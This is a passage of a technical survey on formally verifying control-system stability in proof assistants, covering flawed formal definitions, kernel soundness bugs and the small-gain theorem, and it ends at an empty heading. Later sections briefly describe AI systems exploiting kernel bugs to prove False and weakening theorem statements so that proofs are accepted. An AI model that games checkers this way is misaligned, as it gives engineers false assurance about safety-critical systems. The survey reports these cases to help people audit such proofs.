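HOL Light proved that the differential equation implies the ratio of polynomials. The table, the range of K₁ and the check for a common factor were then calculated by hand. The Routh–Hurwitz criterion and the fact that poles with negative real part imply bounded motion came from a textbook. Rashid and Hasan verify the vehicle's gain margin, which measures how much the gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. The margin is a formula evaluated at a frequency that the user supplies, and no theorem in the paper concludes that the vehicle is stable.

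### Wrong equations in a cell-injection robot

Proofs at this level can still catch important mistakes. In *Formal Analysis of Robotic Cell Injection Systems using Theorem Proving*, Rashid and Hasan (2018) study a robot that pushes a fine pipette into a living cell. It must push hard enough to pierce the membrane without damaging it through excess force. In one equation, the position error should respond to the contact force as a mass attached to a spring and damper would. Another equation describes the motion of the table that carries the cell. Together they determine the motor torques, and Rashid and Hasan had to prove that the published torque formula follows from them.

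It did not follow, because the formula, taken from an earlier simulation study, lacked the matrix that converts between positions on the table and positions in the camera image. Rashid and Hasan then tried the formula from an earlier model-checking study (model checking explores the states of a simplified, discrete version of a system). That formula included the matrix but used the actual force where the desired force belonged. They then proved a third version. The whole development took 745 lines and 17 hours.

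Simulations had not revealed the missing matrix, perhaps because a wrong formula can still produce plausible curves. The finished theorem states that the force law and the table's dynamics imply the torque law, but it does not cover whether the pipette settles.

### Stability through root formulas

*Formal Stability Analysis of Control Systems* (Ahmed, Hasan and Awwad, 2019, presented at a workshop in 2018) defines stability in HOL Light through the roots of the characteristic polynomial, which is the denominator of the transfer function before any cancellation. It also formalises the roots of quadratic, cubic and quartic polynomials, so a user can write down each root and prove that its real part is negative. Ahmed, Hasan and Awwad automated much of the process so that engineers with little knowledge of formal methods can use it, and they applied it to controllers for power converters in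 smart grids. *Formalization of Stability Theory* (Ahmed, Hasan and colleagues, 2022) presents a similar framework for power electronics.

The submersible's denominator has degree four, the highest this method can handle. But the general quartic formula nests square roots inside cube roots, so deriving a range like −0.382 < K₁ < 22.80 from it would be much harder than filling in Routh's table.

The method works only up to degree four. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula gives the roots of a polynomial of degree five or higher in terms of its coefficients (Math24, *Routh-Hurwitz Criterion*). HOL Light's automatic tactic can prove the transfer function of a system of order 5 to 20, but the root formulas can't prove that such a system is stable. Real designs soon reach degree five. With K₁ = 10 and K₂ = 0, for example, the submersible settles at only 96 percent of the commanded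 pitch, and the usual remedy, integral action, raises the degree from four to five.

### Tests that work for any degree

Researchers have proved more about polynomial roots in other proof assistants. *Schur's Theorem on the Stability of Networks* (Schwarzweller and Rowińska-Schwarzweller, 2006) uses Mizar, whose proof language resembles ordinary mathematical prose. It proves the correctness of a test that decides whether a polynomial of any degree is Hurwitz, meaning that all its roots have negative real parts.

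The test lowers the degree one step at a time. From a polynomial f, form a companion f\* by taking the complex conjugate of every coefficient and changing the sign of those that belong to odd powers. Pick any number c with negative real part. If |f(c)| ≥ |f\*(c)|, then f is not Hurwitz. Otherwise f is Hurwitz exactly when

(f\*(c)·f − f(c)·f\*)/(s − c)

is Hurwitz, and this polynomial has a lower degree.

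For the small loop, f = s + 2 and f\* = 2 − s. With c = −1, f(c) = 1 and f\*(c) = 3, so the test continues. The new polynomial is (3(s + 2) − (2 − s))/(s + 1) = 4. This is a nonzero constant, so it has no roots and is Hurwitz. For the bare plant, f = s − 1 and f\* = −1 − s. With c = −1, f(c) = −2 and f\*(c) = 0, so the test correctly rejects the polynomial at once.

The same two researchers later proved a second criterion in Mizar (Rowińska-Schwarzweller and Schwarzweller, *A Test for the Stability of Networks*, 2013). It splits a polynomial with positive coefficients into its even and odd powers. If the ratio of the two parts is the impedance of a circuit of only coils and capacitors, and the ratio's degree matches the polynomial's, then the polynomial is Hurwitz. For s + 2, the ratio is 2/s, the impedance of a half-farad capacitor. In *On Building a Knowledge Base for Stability Theory*,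 they explain that engineers need exact tests because poles in signal processing often lie so close to the stability boundary that rounding errors can put them on the wrong side, and because transfer functions in communication networks can have degrees of 128 and higher.

*Count the Number of Complex Roots* (Li, 2026) provides a procedure, verified in Isabelle, that counts the roots of a polynomial in a half-plane, and names the Routh–Hurwitz test as a possible application. The procedure uses how the value p(iω) of the polynomial turns around 0 as ω runs from −∞ to ∞. Each root in the left half-plane adds half a revolution anticlockwise, and each root in the right half-plane adds half a revolution clockwise. For example, s + 2 has the value 2 + iω, which turns anticlockwise, and s − 1 has the value −1 + iω, which turns clockwise. The procedure computes the total turn exactly from sign changes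 in a sequence of remainders from repeated polynomial division.

Li and Paulson described the method in *Evaluating Winding Numbers and Counting Complex Roots through Cauchy Indices in Isabelle/HOL* (2018). *Counting Polynomial Roots in Isabelle/HOL* (2018) then extended it to polynomials with roots on the boundary of the half-plane, such as the submersible's denominator when K₁ is at its upper limit.

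Routh's table performs essentially the same divisions in a compact layout, so most of the mathematics behind the Routh–Hurwitz criterion has a machine-checked proof, though the table itself does not seem to have one. This matters in practice because the root-counting procedure needs numerical coefficients. It could certify the submersible at K₁ = 10, while the table gives the whole range of safe gains at once. HOL Light checked the submersible's transfer function and Isabelle checked the root-counting procedure, but no published proof seems to combine the two results for a robot.

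The Nyquist criterion, another standard stability test, does not appear to have a machine-checked proof in any system. It uses the transfer function L around the loop, which for the balancing robot is 3/(s − 1). The closed loop is stable when 1 + L(s) has no zeros with real part zero or greater. *Continuous-time Lower Bounds for Gradient-based Algorithms* (2020) sketches the standard proof, which uses Cauchy's argument principle to relate those zeros to how often the curve L(iω) encircles −1. For the balancing robot, the curve is a circle through −3 and 0. It encircles −1 once anticlockwise, as stability requires for a plant with one unstable pole. If the base controller pushed back with half the tilt instead of three times it, the circle would reach only −0.5 and the robot would fall. Isabelle has a theory of winding numbers, so a proof looks feasible there.

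Such a proof would be useful because Nyquist's test handles delays. A delay's transfer function is not a ratio of polynomials, so Routh's table does not apply to loops that contain one. With w = 0, the small loop becomes unstable if its measurements arrive more than about 0.44 seconds late.

### Vehicle platoons and their monitors

The platoon study by Rashid and colleagues builds on the same Laplace library. A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close together, here all of the same mass m. In the simplest strategy every vehicle tries to keep a constant distance from the one in front, using a gain k on relative position and a gain c on relative speed. If zₙ is the n-th spacing error, then

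zₙ'' + (c/m)zₙ' + (k/m)zₙ = (c/m)zₙ₋₁' + (k/m)zₙ₋₁.

HOL Light proves that the transfer function from one spacing error to the next is

Zₙ/Zₙ₋₁ = ((c/m)s + k/m)/(s² + (c/m)s + k/m).

Errors shrink on their way down the line where the size of this ratio at s = iω is less than 1. The squared size of the numerator is (k/m)² + (cω/m)², and that of the denominator is (k/m − ω²)² + (cω/m)². The terms with c are equal and drop out. What remains is (k/m)² < (k/m − ω²)², and for ω > 0 this simplifies to

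ω² > 2k/m.

So spacing errors shrink only at frequencies above √(2k/m). Slower oscillations grow from each vehicle to the next, whatever the value of c. With m = 1,000 kilograms, k = 500 newtons per metre and c = 1,000 newton-seconds per metre, the threshold is 1 radian per second. An oscillation at half that frequency grows by 26 percent per vehicle and is more than ten times as large after ten vehicles.

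Rashid and colleagues describe a platoon as stable if *any* oscillation dies out towards the tail. Their formal definition takes a single frequency ω as an argument, and their conditions for this strategy include 0 < ω and 2k/m < ω², the inequality just derived. The theorem is correct, but it proves that an oscillation shrinks by assuming that it is fast enough to shrink. For constant spacing, the claim that any oscillation dies out is false for every positive k.

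The theorem also requires the transforms of the spacing errors to exist at s = iω. Under the library's definition, this means that each error already decays exponentially in time.

One of their other strategies could support a stronger theorem. If each vehicle's gap grows with its speed, by the distance it travels in h seconds, the coefficient of zₙ' becomes (c + kh)/m. The same calculation then shows that errors shrink at every frequency above zero as long as h(2c + kh) ≥ 2m. For the numbers above, h must be at least 0.83 seconds. This condition doesn't depend on frequency, only on quantities that an engineer can choose or measure.

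Rashid and colleagues also turn their conditions into run-time monitors. A log of the platoon is a list of events, each with the platoon's parameters and a frequency. For the constant-spacing strategy, the monitor checks that every event has valid parameters (such as a positive mass and more than one vehicle) and satisfies 0 < ω and 2k/m < ω². The check runs as a proof inside HOL Light and takes about 3 seconds for 1,000 randomly generated events. The monitor works on recorded data, but they suggest translating the conditions into the controller's code for use on the road.

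A monitor of this kind detects when a theorem's conditions have failed, which the theorem alone cannot do. But the inequality contains only k, m and ω, so the monitor never compares the measured spacing of one vehicle with that of the next. A real disturbance also contains many frequencies at once, so it is unclear what ω should be at a given moment. Comparing the sizes of successive spacing errors would test the property directly.

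### The Laplace transform in Lean

Lean has also had a Laplace transform since August 2026. *A Formalization of the Laplace Transform and Its Inversion in Lean 4* (Goldberg and Vinciguerra, 2026) proves many of the same results as the HOL Light library, including the rule for repeated derivatives, in about 2,900 lines. Its hypotheses are somewhat more general, since they require only that the integrals converge and the leftover terms at infinity vanish, not that the function be of exponential order.

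The main addition is a theorem that recovers a signal from its Laplace transform. None of the HOL Light results above does this, although control engineers do it whenever they read a pole at −2 as a motion that decays like e⁻²ᵗ. The formula integrates eˢᵗF(s) along the vertical line s = γ + ir in the complex plane, with γ fixed, and divides by 2πi. Textbooks usually prove it by closing the line into a loop and applying the residue theorem, but Lean's library does not yet have enough residue theory. Goldberg and Vinciguerra instead integrate over r from −T to T, exchange the order of two integrals, and obtain an average of the signal that concentrates around time t and converges to f(t) as T grows.

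This theorem requires eˢᵗF(s) to be absolutely integrable along the whole line, which is stricter than it looks. Suppose the small loop starts upright and the policy holds w at 1. The tilt then has the transform 1/(s(s + 2)), which falls off like 1/r² and satisfies the requirement. If the robot instead starts at a tilt of 0.5 with w = 0, the transform is 0.5/(s + 2), which falls off only like 1/r, so the integral of its absolute value diverges. The theorem as stated therefore cannot recover the decaying motion of a robot released from a tilt, which is a basic case in stability analysis.

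Goldberg and Vinciguerra apply their transform to an oscillator, y'' + ω²y = 0 with y(0) = 0 and y'(0) = ω. They prove that the transform of y equals that of sin(ωt) at a chosen s, but do not conclude that y is the sine. They also leave convolution for later. Convolution expresses the output of a linear system as an integral of its past input, weighted by the system's response to a brief unit impulse. For the small loop, the impulse response is e⁻²ᵗ, whose integral is 1/2, which gives the bound |x| ≤ 1/2 for |w| ≤ 1. A proof that starts from the transfer function would need convolution to reach that bound.

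Doll and Shames's stability library is, to their knowledge, the first in Lean. It avoids the issue by using Lyapunov functions instead of a transform.

### Why a neural network has no transfer function

Doubling the input of a linear system doubles its output. If the system also responds the same way at all times, the ratio of the output's transform to the input's transform is the same for every input, and this ratio is the transfer function. A neural network, even one with a single neuron, generally has no such fixed ratio.

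The rectified linear unit, the most common kind of artificial neuron, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. It has no transfer function, because the ratio of the output's Laplace transform to the input's depends on the input. The ratio is 1 for the input e⁻ᵗ, which the unit returns unchanged, and 0 for the input −e⁻ᵗ, for which it returns 0.

If the small loop uses that neuron as its policy and multiplies the neuron's output by 3, then w = 3x for positive tilts and w = 0 for negative ones. A robot that leans to the positive side follows x' = x and falls, while one that leans to the negative side follows x' = −2x and recovers. No linear equation with constant coefficients describes this closed loop, so it has no poles and violates hypothesis 4 of Rashid and Hasan's theorem.

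An engineer can replace a smooth network with its slope at one operating point and calculate a transfer function for that linear approximation. The transfer function describes only small motions around that point, and this neuron has no slope at x = 0. When the input comes from a camera, the policy's output also depends on lighting, background and anything else in view, none of which appears in the loop's equations.

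## What the proof checker leaves to human judgement

The proof checker's kernel uses whatever definition of "stable" someone typed in and cannot check that it matches the intended meaning. A person therefore has to read the theorem statement and every definition it uses, but not the checked proof.

### A missing constant in a dialysis study

Rashid, Abed and Hasan (2025), in *Formalization of Biological Circuit Block Diagrams for formally analyzing Biomedical Control Systems*, apply HOL Light's Laplace library to kidney dialysis. A machine removes excess fluid from the patient's trunk, and fluid moves between the trunk, arms and legs. For the arms, the printed equation is

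V_A' = −k_A V_A + k_TA V_T,

where V_A and V_T are the fluid volumes in the arms and trunk, and the two constants set how fast fluid leaves and enters the arms. With zero initial conditions, the transform gives

V_A/V_T = k_TA/(s + k_A).

The paper prints two theorems about this system, one for its block diagram and one for its differential equation. Both conclude 1/(s + k_A), without k_TA. The units are also wrong. The result should be a ratio of two volumes, which has no unit, but 1/(s + k_A) has units of time. HOL Light's real numbers carry no units, so the kernel cannot detect this mismatch.

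An error in the numerator of the transfer function leaves the pole at −k_A, so a stability result would still hold, but the predicted size of the response would be wrong. In the small loop with a set-point, x' = −2x + 2r, so X/R = 2/(s + 2). An engineer who dropped the 2 from the numerator would predict that the robot settles at half the commanded tilt.

HOL Light cannot have derived the printed conclusion from the printed equation, unless the theorem's other hypotheses contradict each other. The theorem covers every positive k_TA, but for k_TA = 2 the equation gives twice the stated ratio. If the formal text contains k_TA and someone dropped it while typing the paper, this is a misprint and doesn't affect the verified result. If the formal definition of the dynamics lacks k_TA, the proof is valid but applies to a different model of the patient. The same formula appears in two theorems, which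 makes a single typing slip less likely, though one may be a copy of the other. Settling the question requires checking the HOL Light source, because that is the text the kernel checked.

Some misprints in this literature are harmless. The submersible's 0.616 was one, and the formal definition had the right number. In the same paper, Rashid and Hasan list a rule for multiplying a signal by a sine. The informal column mistakenly has a cosine, but the HOL Light column beside it has the sine.

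### A feedback sum that diverges

The dialysis study also defines a general feedback block, with a forward path α and a feedback path β. An engineer would find its output y from its input v by solving y = α(v + βy), which gives

y/v = α/(1 − αβ) whenever αβ ≠ 1.

Rashid and colleagues instead add up the signal's contributions from each trip around the loop, which in principle gives the infinite sum α(1 + αβ + (αβ)² + …). The sum equals α/(1 − αβ) only when the loop gain |αβ| is less than one.

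For the small loop, α = 1/(s − 1) and β = −3. At s = 0, α is −1 and αβ is 3, so the sum in brackets is 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + …, which diverges even though the loop is stable. The correct formula gives −1/(1 − 3) = 1/2, the tilt at which the robot settles when the policy holds w at 1. For steady oscillations, s = iω, the sum converges only when ω is above 2.83 radians per second.

HOL Light still assigns the diverging sum a value. It defines an infinite sum as the number to which the partial sums converge, picked by the choice operator ε, which Blanqui and Gontard (2026) describe in *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally*. The axiom for ε is that if anything has a property P, then εP has it too. If nothing has the property, εP is still some object of the right type, but the axiom gives no information about it. A proof that the small loop's feedback block equals 1/2 at s = 0 would therefore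 get stuck. That is a fairly good outcome, because an engineer notices when a proof fails.

The sum in the printed definition also starts at αβ when it should start at 1, so it leaves out the signal that passes through without going round the loop. At s = 5, where the series converges, the printed definition gives −3/28 instead of the correct 1/7. This too could be a misprint.

### A phase margin that is never negative

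The phase margin measures how much extra lag a loop tolerates. To find it, an engineer takes the frequency at which the loop's transfer function L(iω) has size 1 and measures how far the angle of L(iω) is from −180° there. For the small loop, L = 3/(s − 1) has size 1 at ω = 2.83, where its angle is −109.5°, so the margin is 70.5°. Dividing the margin in radians, 1.23, by 2.83 gives the longest tolerable delay, the 0.44 seconds found earlier.

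The 2017 HOL Light library defines the phase margin as π + Arg(L). This formula works here if Arg returns −109.5°. But HOL Light's Arg ranges from 0 to 2π, as Paulson (2021) pointed out to other Isabelle developers in *complex argument function(s)* and a comment in Isabelle's source code confirms. So Arg returns 250.5°, and the margin comes out as 430.5°. An engineer who converted that margin into a delay would conclude that the robot can tolerate 2.66 seconds.

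The definition can't produce a value below 180°, so every loop, including unstable ones, passes the test "the phase margin is positive". With the more common range, from −π to π, the small loop's margin would be right, but no loop would ever have a negative margin. With HOL Light's range, Arg(L) − π would work, giving 70.5° for the small loop and −20° for a loop whose angle is −200°.

The formal definition of gain margin, 20 log₁₀|L|, lacks the usual minus sign. The omission is in the formal definition itself, so it is not a misprint. With K₁ = 10 and K₂ = 0, the submersible's gain can rise by a factor of 2.28 before the loop becomes unstable. Most engineers would write this margin as +7.2 decibels, but the formal definition gives −7.2, which they would read as a sign of instability. The submersible is unaffected because a gain margin was verified for it.

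### Theorems that hold for empty reasons

An impossible hypothesis such as the mistyped bound |x(0)| ≤ −1/2 is easy to spot, but contradictions can also arise between hypotheses that look reasonable separately. Suppose someone assumes the following about the small loop:

- The plant follows x' = x + u.
- The controller computes u = −3x + w, with |w| ≤ 1.
- The motors never push harder than 1, so |u| ≤ 1.
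- The robot starts at a tilt of 1.5.

At the start, −3x is −4.5, so u is at most −3.5, which contradicts |u| ≤ 1. A proof assistant will therefore accept a proof that this robot is upright within a second, even though a real robot with those motors would fall from that tilt. The second line should instead state that u is −3x + w limited to the range from −1 to 1.

*The Equational Theories Project* (2025), a report on a large collaborative project in Lean, distinguishes contradictory hypotheses from a fault in the kernel. Either can lead to a proof of False, from which anything follows, but with contradictory hypotheses the kernel has worked correctly. A good defence is to also prove that some motion satisfies all the hypotheses. For the small loop's original theorem, x = 0 and w = 0 is enough. A more demanding example is better, because a robot that never moves satisfies many hypotheses trivially.

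Definitions can be empty too. An empty definition can make a theorem worthless if it appears in the theorem's statement, but it is harmless if used only inside the proof, since the kernel still requires every later step to follow from what is actually there. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) discusses an objection to the AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. It reports that a critic named Nielsen found a condition meant to describe some geometry but defined as True. Nielsen concluded that the archive proved only a tautology, which doesn't follow from that finding.

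### Division by zero and other default values

Lean's functions must return a value for every input of the right type. Mejari and colleagues warn that Lean therefore sets y/0 = 0. In their example, an engineer estimates an unknown parameter θ from one measurement y = φθ by computing y/φ. If φ is 0, the measurement contains no information about θ, yet Lean still returns an estimate of 0. Lean accepts a proof that y/φ = θ only if the theorem assumes φ ≠ 0.

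Lean's convention that division by zero gives 0 is more dangerous when it makes an unstable system look stable. Under this convention, the bare plant 1/(s − 1) has the value 0 at s = 1, so if a pole is defined as a point where the transfer function "has no finite value", no system has any poles. A formal definition has to use the denominator, or the growth of the function near the point.

*ProofVMM* (2026), an audit of Lean proofs, lists these silent default values among the causes of unfaithful statements. It also gives the example of the greatest lower bound of an empty set of real numbers, which Lean defines as 0. Suppose an engineer defines settling time as the greatest lower bound of all times after which the tilt stays below 2 percent of its starting value. With w = 0, the small loop's settling time is 1.96 seconds. With w = 3x, the robot falls, so the set is empty and the settling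 time is 0. The engineer could then prove that the falling robot settles within one second, even though the same claim is false for the stable robot.

### A gap in a textbook lemma

Formalising can also expose a fault in a statement that people have long accepted. Engineers often fit a plant model to measured data, and for this they need to separate the effect of the commands from noise. Lennart Ljung's standard textbook describes the disturbance v as filtered noise,

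v(t) = h(0)e(t) + h(1)e(t − 1) + h(2)e(t − 2) + …,

where e(t) is the noise at step t. Its Lemma 3.1 gives conditions under which an inverse filter recovers e(t) exactly from present and past values of v.

Mejari and colleagues formalised the lemma in Lean and got stuck at one step. The textbook proof substitutes one infinite series into another and regroups the terms by their total delay. Regrouping never changes a finite sum, but it can change an infinite one. Their counterexample uses the filter v(t) = e(t) − e(t − 1)/2, whose inverse is

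e(t) = v(t) + v(t − 1)/2 + v(t − 2)/4 + …

Let e(t) = 2⁻ᵗ at every step, including negative ones. Then e(t − 1)/2 is also 2⁻ᵗ, so v is always 0. The inverse filter returns 0 instead of 2⁻ᵗ.

This sequence was 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as large a thousand steps before t = 0, so nobody would call it noise, but the lemma does not exclude it. Mejari and colleagues proved that the lemma holds as written if the noise is bounded. For white noise, which may be unbounded but has finite variance, it holds with probability one. The proof bounds the expected sum of the absolute values of all the terms, so that sum is finite with probability one and the terms can be regrouped.

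The correction makes no difference to practical engineering. Lean only rejected the regrouping until the researchers could justify it, and did not find the counterexample. The researchers learned that the lemma needed a condition while they were looking for a justification.

### How far to trust the prover

A fault in the kernel can also produce a false theorem. HOL Light has a strong record here, and according to the dialysis study, the CakeML project has verified its kernel. CakeML is a programming language with a compiler that its developers have proved correct. The verified kernel is written in CakeML, so the guarantee does not automatically extend to the usual OCaml version.

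Blanqui and Gontard provide a different kind of check by translating HOL Light's Multivariate library, which has over 20,000 theorems and underlies the Laplace transform work, into Rocq. Rocq checked the resulting 91 gigabytes of proofs in 21 hours. A second kernel makes an undetected false inference very unlikely, but it would accept π + Arg(L) just as the first did.

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Lean's kernel failed to check one argument in certain nested type definitions. The developers had a fix an hour after receiving a short proof of False. Nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the disproof because the week-old version Kumar used had an unrelated bug that the same proof exploited.

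AI systems have found several other faults. The release notes of Lean (2026) credit Patrick Hulin, helped by GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding one that the developers fixed days before the Collatz bug. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that Lean 4.34.0 fixed three more, which OpenAI had found by having AI attack the system. An OpenAI agent used one of them to write two different proofs of False.

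Paulson (2026), who created Isabelle, notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had such bugs too. Paulson sees the Collatz case as an argument for small kernels. HOL Light, for example, builds its data types from simpler logic outside the kernel, so it has no equivalent of the code that failed in Lean. Paulson also doubts the value of independent checkers, knowing of no case in which one had caught a false proof that the main kernel accepted. De Moura replies in effect that fooling both checkers took two separate bugs, and reports that nanoda caught all the further faults that OpenAI's first search found. That is decent evidence for running a second checker, provided both are up to date.

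Since October 2026, Lean has shipped with four additional kernels. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes one called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from sets, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of False. Lean's official kernel checked this consistency proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, recall that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory with infinitely many "inaccessible" cardinals is. The compiler could still introduce errors, so con-leche has also been translated into the programming language Rust, with a proof that the translation follows the same checking algorithm.

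The known kernel bugs are unlikely to affect a stability proof written in good faith. The Collatz bug, for instance, could be triggered only by code that sent an unusual definition directly to the kernel. An AI system that has learned to get proofs accepted by any means is more likely to exploit such a bug, and checking the proof with several kernels is an easy precaution.

Other tools besides KeYmaera X also depend on programs far larger than any proof kernel. Doll and Shames point out that VeriDrone, a Rocq project for verifying drones, uses the solver Z3 for some of its proofs. Lean's optional native_decide runs compiled code and accepts the answer as proved. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that this requires trusting the whole compiler, and that known compiler bugs have yielded proofs of False.

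A solver can help without being trusted if it returns a certificate that the kernel can check. In the small loop, V = x² changes at the rate −4x² + 2xw. A solver might search for an upper bound and return the identity

−4x² + 2xw = w²/4 − (2x − w/2)².

The kernel only has to multiply out the square to confirm that V' is at most w²/4, so it doesn't matter how the solver found the identity. The Equational Theories Project used outside provers this way, and a language model can be used similarly.

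### Statements written by AI

Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, wrote the Lean code for the noise-filter lemma, and Mejari and colleagues reviewed the statements. This division of labour is sensible because Lean's kernel checks a proof regardless of who wrote it, but cannot check that a statement has the intended meaning.

A mistake that makes a statement too strong usually surfaces when the proof fails. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but nobody can prove it. If a mistake makes the statement too weak, the proof still succeeds and the mistake can remain unnoticed.

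An AI system asked to produce a checked theorem can therefore succeed by weakening the theorem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that a system translating mathematics into Lean could easily change the meaning to get a proof accepted. Suppose an engineer asks for a proof that the small robot returns to upright for any policy with |w| ≤ 1. This claim is false, since w = 1 leaves the robot leaning at 0.5. If the AI adds the hypothesis that w fades to zero over time, the theorem becomes true and Lean will accept a proof, but the theorem is nearly useless because nobody knows whether the policy's output ever fades.

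Bastounis and colleagues also show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof. This kind of mismatch matters less for a robot, because if the formal statement is right, the theorem holds whether or not the Lean proof follows the paper's argument. But it would matter to an engineer who wanted to adapt the written argument to another robot.

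A large amount of checked code can also mislead. Xena reports that about 38 of the 290 OpenAI mathematics papers released with Lean code do not state their main theorem in that code. OpenAI never claimed that they did. *ProofVMM* describes a contribution with 21 kernel-checked theorems, none of which was a step towards the stated goal.

Reading the statement can take a lot of work. According to Xena, one recent AI-written theorem about finite groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which perhaps nobody has checked carefully. Stability theorems are easier to read. Doll and Shames's Lean definition of stability fits on one line, and a full statement about a robot would add its equations, its controller and the limits on its policy. An engineer can probably read all of that in an afternoon with help from someone who knows Lean.

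Mejari and colleagues recommend writing the theorem statement first, with Lean's placeholder "sorry" for the proof, and comparing it symbol by symbol with the intended claim before starting the proof. Once the proof is finished, a single command lists the axioms it depends on. Their proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, which shows that no placeholder or added axiom remains.

It also helps to test definitions on systems whose behaviour is known. Before relying on a formal definition of stability, an engineer can ask for a proof that x' = −2x satisfies it and that x' = x does not. The settling-time definition fails this test, and so does the phase-margin definition, which should give 70.5° for the small loop. An AI can write these proofs too, as long as a person chooses the examples and knows the right answers.

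## Treating the policy as an unknown block of bounded size

If a stability theorem holds for every policy whose output stays within some bound, it can cover a neural network that nobody has analysed. The wrapper around the network then has to enforce the bound, usually by clamping the output. Control theorists developed the mathematics around 1960 for components that engineers could describe only roughly.

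### Finite gain and the small-gain theorem

The theory treats the plant and the policy as blocks that turn an input signal into an output signal. It measures the size of a signal with a norm. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), in *Input–Output Stability*, recommend the maximum norm, the largest absolute value the signal reaches, for limits on amplitude. For limits on energy they recommend the energy norm, the square root of the integral of the signal's square. Write ‖u‖_T for the norm of u up to time T. A block with input u and output y has finite gain if there are constants γ and β such that

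‖y‖_T ≤ γ‖u‖_T + β

for every input u and every time T. The smallest γ that works is the block's gain. The bias β allows for output that does not scale with the input, such as motion left over from a starting tilt.

In the small loop, the block from w to x has gain 1/2 in both norms. For the maximum norm, this is the earlier result that |w| ≤ 1 keeps |x| within 1/2. For the energy norm, suppose the loop starts from rest. Integrating (x²)' = −4x² + 2xw up to time T gives x(T)² on the left side, which is not negative, so 2‖x‖² is at most the integral of xw. That integral is at most ‖x‖‖w‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so ‖x‖ ≤ ‖w‖/2.

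In the closed loop, the plant block receives e₁ = w + d₁, where d₁ is a disturbance such as a gust, and outputs x. The policy block receives e₂ = x + d₂, where d₂ is an observation error, and outputs w. The plant block has gain γ₁ and bias β₁, and the policy block has gain γ₂ and bias β₂. By the small-gain theorem, if γ₁γ₂ < 1, the closed loop has finite gain from the disturbances to e₁ and e₂.

The proof uses only the triangle inequality and the two gain bounds:

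‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + γ₂‖e₂‖ + β₂,
‖e₂‖ ≤ ‖d₂‖ + γ₁‖e₁‖ + β₁.

Substituting the second line into the first gives

(1 − γ₁γ₂)‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + γ₂‖d₂‖ + γ₂β₁ + β₂,

and dividing by 1 − γ₁γ₂ bounds e₁. The same steps bound e₂. All the norms run only up to time T, which matters because moving γ₁γ₂‖e₁‖ to the left side is legitimate only if ‖e₁‖ is finite. Over all time it might be infinite, and ruling that out is the purpose of the theorem.

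For the small loop, γ₁ is 1/2, so any policy with gain below 2 is safe. The limit is exact because the policy w = 2x cancels the base controller's pull and leaves the robot at its current tilt. With w = 3x, the product of the gains is 3/2 and the robot falls, although each block is stable on its own.

The theorem also covers policies that react late. A delay has gain 1, so a policy with gain below 2 cannot destabilise the small loop however old its camera images are, which is useful for a policy that runs at 6 hertz. However, the theorem does not take into account the sign of the policy's output. The policy w = −3x pushes the robot back towards upright and improves stability if it acts at once, but its gain of 3 is too high for the theorem. With a delay of more than about 1.03 seconds, the same policy does make the loop unstable.

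### Proofs in Isabelle and Lean

*Towards Formal Proofs of Feedback Control Theory* (Jasim and Veres, 2017) proves the small-gain theorem in Isabelle for the energy norm. The proof follows Khalil's textbook and is essentially the one above. Most of the work went into the foundations, because Isabelle's library had no suitable norm. Jasim and Veres first had to prove the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for integrals and Minkowski's inequality, which is the triangle inequality for the energy norm. The proof files, which they released as *Formal proof of the small-gain theorem by interactive theorem proving* (2020), keep this material separate from the main theorem.

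Their theorem assumes that the loop equations have exactly one solution for every pair of disturbances. The paper also takes all signals, including those inside the loop, from one space, which it describes as containing signals with finite energy. If the formal definition also requires finite energy, the hypotheses already exclude a robot that falls over, and the theorem only adds a numerical bound on a motion known to be finite. The usual remedy is to use a larger space, whose signals need finite energy only up to each time T.

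Doll and Shames use that larger space in Lean and drop the assumption about solutions. They describe the closed loop as a relation, the set of all pairs of disturbances and loop signals that satisfy the equations. The theorem bounds every pair in the set, whether a given disturbance has one solution, several or none. Describing the loop as a relation goes back to Zames in the 1960s and makes the formal proof much simpler. Their version also includes the bias and holds for every p-norm from p = 1 up to the maximum norm.

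A theorem without the assumption about solutions can apply to a particular run and still bound nothing. Suppose the policy outputs w = x up to a tilt of 0.5 and w = −x beyond it, so its gain is 1, which is below 2. Let a steady gust d₁ = 1 push the robot from upright. The tilt follows x' = −x + 1 and reaches 0.5 after 0.69 seconds. At 0.5 the equation requires the tilt to keep rising, but just beyond 0.5 it requires the tilt to fall, so no motion satisfies the equation from then on. Jasim and Veres's theorem does not apply to this run, and although Doll and Shames's theorem does, there is no solution for it to bound. A real computer would switch w back and forth and hold the tilt near 0.5, and a proof about this switching has to model the computer's steps.

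To use the Lean theorem on the small loop, someone still has to prove that the plant block has gain 1/2. The existence theorems missing from Lean are an obstacle here too, especially if the policy's output jumps. An explicit solution, the integral of e⁻²⁽ᵗ⁻ˢ⁾w(s) over past times s, again avoids the need for them.

The policy's side is easier. In any single run, an output w that satisfies |w| ≤ k|x| is the tilt x multiplied by a factor that varies over time between −k and k. Doll and Shames prove, as a test example, that multiplication by a bounded function has finite gain.

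### What a clamp guarantees

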